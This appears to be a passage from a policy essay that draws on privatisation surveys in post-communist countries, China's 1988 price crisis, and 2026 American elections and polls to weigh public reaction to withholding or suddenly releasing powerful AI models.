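Resentment of privatisation lasted long after the first elections. In autumn 2006, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the World Bank interviewed 1,000 people in each of 28 post-communist countries and asked what should happen to most privatised companies. *Everyone Hates Privatization, but Why?* (Denisova, Eller and colleagues, 2011) gives the overall results.

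| Preferred policy | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Leave companies with their owners, with no change | 19% |
| Leave them with their owners, who must pay what the assets are worth | 35% |
| Take them back and keep them in state hands | 29% |
| Take them back and sell them again more openly | 17% |

About four fifths wanted some change to privatisation, but fewer than a third wanted permanent state ownership. Many people who disliked privatisation evidently objected to how the state had carried it out or how little the owners had paid. Denisova and colleagues found that people who had worked longer in the state sector during the transition were more likely to object on grounds of fairness, while people with skills suited only to a planned economy objected mainly because they preferred state ownership. Retraining might win over people whose skills have lost their value, but it would not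 address complaints that the owners cheated.

In *Who Wants To Revise Privatization?*, Denisova, Eller and colleagues (2009) report that support for taking back privatised companies averaged 46.7% across 28 countries, ranging from 24.8% in the Czech Republic to 67.8% in Azerbaijan. A majority supported it in 11 of the countries. Support generally did not depend on whether a country had used vouchers, whether it had sold its firms or given them away, or how many years had passed since privatisation.

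The Czech Republic and Estonia are evidence against the idea that fast privatisation always leaves lasting anger. Both privatised quickly, the Czech Republic with vouchers, and Estonia was among the countries where people were most willing to leave owners alone (44% wanted no change). The figure was even higher in Belarus (47%), perhaps because it had privatised so little. People were no happier with privatisation in Latin America, which had never had central planning. Across 17 countries there, the share who thought privatisation had not benefited their country rose from half in 1998 to about two thirds in 2003.

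The survey also casts doubt on the gradualists' hope that people who gain from one step will support the next. Denisova and colleagues compared entrepreneurs, managers and professionals, whose skills were the most useful in a market economy, with everyone else. Where the law put strong limits on rulers, about 25% of the skilled group wanted to take companies back, compared with 40% of the others. Where those limits were weakest, as in Uzbekistan, about 70% of both groups did. People with useful skills apparently don't defend a reform if corrupt officials can take what they earn from it.

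### China's crisis of 1988 and 1989

Gradual reform provoked a backlash in China even though its leaders faced no elections. By 1988 many people were angry at officials who bought goods at planned prices and resold them at market prices. That spring Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, decided to end the two-price system by freeing most prices within about five years. In May the government raised the prices of meat, eggs, vegetables and sugar in the cities. In July it freed the prices of the best brands of cigarettes and liquor, some of which soon cost several times as much.

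State media announced the larger plan on 19 August, and the government put it aside by the end of the month after panic buying and bank withdrawals. Consumer prices rose by nearly 19% in 1988, after rising 7% in 1987. The increases frightened people who had grown up with almost fixed prices, and wages in many state offices and schools lagged behind.

The next spring, students occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing after the death of Hu Yaobang, a reformist leader whom the party had forced out. They asked for a freer press, talks with the government and action against corruption. Workers joined them, and an independent union complained about inflation and the privileges of officials. On the night of 3 June the army cleared the streets around the square, killing hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. The party dismissed its general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, who had run much of the economic reform.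 Market reform stalled until Deng revived it in 1992. The government then freed most of the remaining prices without another panic.

Both schools can cite this episode. Gradualists can say that the trouble came when Deng rushed to finish reforms that had worked well in steps. Advocates of the big bang can reply that Poland never had years of double prices for officials to exploit, and that China's delay had made people angrier. Each explanation seems partly right. The announcement set off the panic, but inflation was already rising because banks had lent too freely, and the students' political demands had separate origins. China's reforms survived partly because the army crushed the protests, so their survival does not show that the public accepted them.

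The corruption is probably more relevant to a staged release of AI. People tolerated different prices for years but objected when they saw insiders get rich from them. A long period of restricted access could cause similar resentment if chosen companies visibly profited while everyone else waited.

### What American voters objected to in 2026

An AI company can release a model without a vote, whereas Balcerowicz and Gaidar needed political approval before they could start their reforms. The public can object only after the release, through consumer pressure, courts and elections. Data centres are an exception, because a town can refuse one before construction starts.

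On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 ballot measures to restrict data-centre construction, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. According to the news organisation Capital B, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents elsewhere complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

These objections are to the local effects of data centres, and a slower release of AI models would do little about them. A developer needs data centres to train a model and to use it internally, whether or not the public has access. Some people may have voted against a data centre because they disliked AI and had no other way to vote on it, but the results alone can't show how many did.

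In the midterm elections on the same day, the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. WilmerHale, a law firm, describes candidates of both parties who campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. But *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside the ballot measures and some local races. It also reported that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and that those favouring more safety rules did well. Such groups choose which races to enter, so their records are only a rough guide to what voters think.

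Leicht warned of some of this in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, well before the midterms. He argued that AI companies had tied themselves too closely to one party and would suffer when the other returned to power. He expected people to rally around the fear of losing work, and thought a single disaster could turn the public against AI as quickly as the Three Mile Island accident turned Americans against nuclear power. The Democrats did return, and candidates campaigned on jobs, but voters have not yet shown the broad revolt he feared.

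Opinion surveys measure attitudes to speed more directly. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The question combines speed with safety, so it can't show how many people would want slower progress for its own sake. The question is also about developing AI, and someone could want slower development but immediate access to whatever already exists.

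In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, 31% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly in 2025, up from 21% in 2023. Models improved greatly in those two years, so faster progress does not automatically reduce trust. These surveys predate the events of 2026, including the withholding of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

The complaints call for different remedies, and delaying public release addresses only some of them.

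| Complaint | Would delaying public release help? |
|---|---|
| Electricity bills, water use and pollution | Very little, because training and internal use continue |
| Job losses | Only if workers know what is coming and can use the time |
| Children's use of chatbots | Only for new models; existing ones need rules about products |
| The pace of AI development | Not unless development slows too |
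| Distrust of AI companies | Perhaps, if the company explains the delay; secrecy could make it worse |

The Denisova surveys suggest why the last row matters. Most respondents who wanted to change privatisation would have accepted private owners, but not on the terms the owners had received. Similarly, people may accept a powerful AI model but object if they learn that a company used it in secret for a year.

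### Reactions to a hold or a sudden release

None of these votes or surveys measures how the public reacts when a company discloses that it is withholding a model, or when it releases a withheld capability all at once. Companies disclosed that they were withholding Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, but the midterms took place months after those holds ended, and the results also reflected many other issues.

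The launch of ChatGPT comes closest to a test of a sudden release. The Pew Research Center regularly polls American adults on whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, about two weeks after the launch. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and then stayed about the same, at 50% in June 2025, although developers released much stronger models in the meantime.

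The surveys can't separate people's reaction to ChatGPT's release from their reaction to the warnings that followed. In those eight months, OpenAI also released GPT-4, and prominent researchers publicly called for a pause and warned that AI could cause human extinction. So although the results look like one shock followed by a period of getting used to AI, they may not support the big-bang argument that people adjust after a single painful change. ChatGPT had also put few people out of work by August 2023, so the rise in concern is weak evidence of how people would respond to a release that put many out of work.

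In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects politics to become most volatile once companies have widely deployed AI that can do human-level work. Governments would then be more willing to consider drastic measures, some sensible and some disastrous. He recommends preparing policies on jobs before that happens. He offers no data, but if he is right, suddenly releasing long-withheld capabilities could cause anger and disruption at the same time.

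Disclosing a hold might avoid this by starting the argument earlier. It might also frighten people about something they can't yet try, as China's announcement did in August 1988. Pollsters could get some direct evidence cheaply by describing the same model to three randomly chosen groups. They would tell one group that the company will release the model tomorrow, another that it will release it in stages over a year, and the third that it has already used it in secret for a year. People may respond differently to a description of a hold than they would after losing a job.
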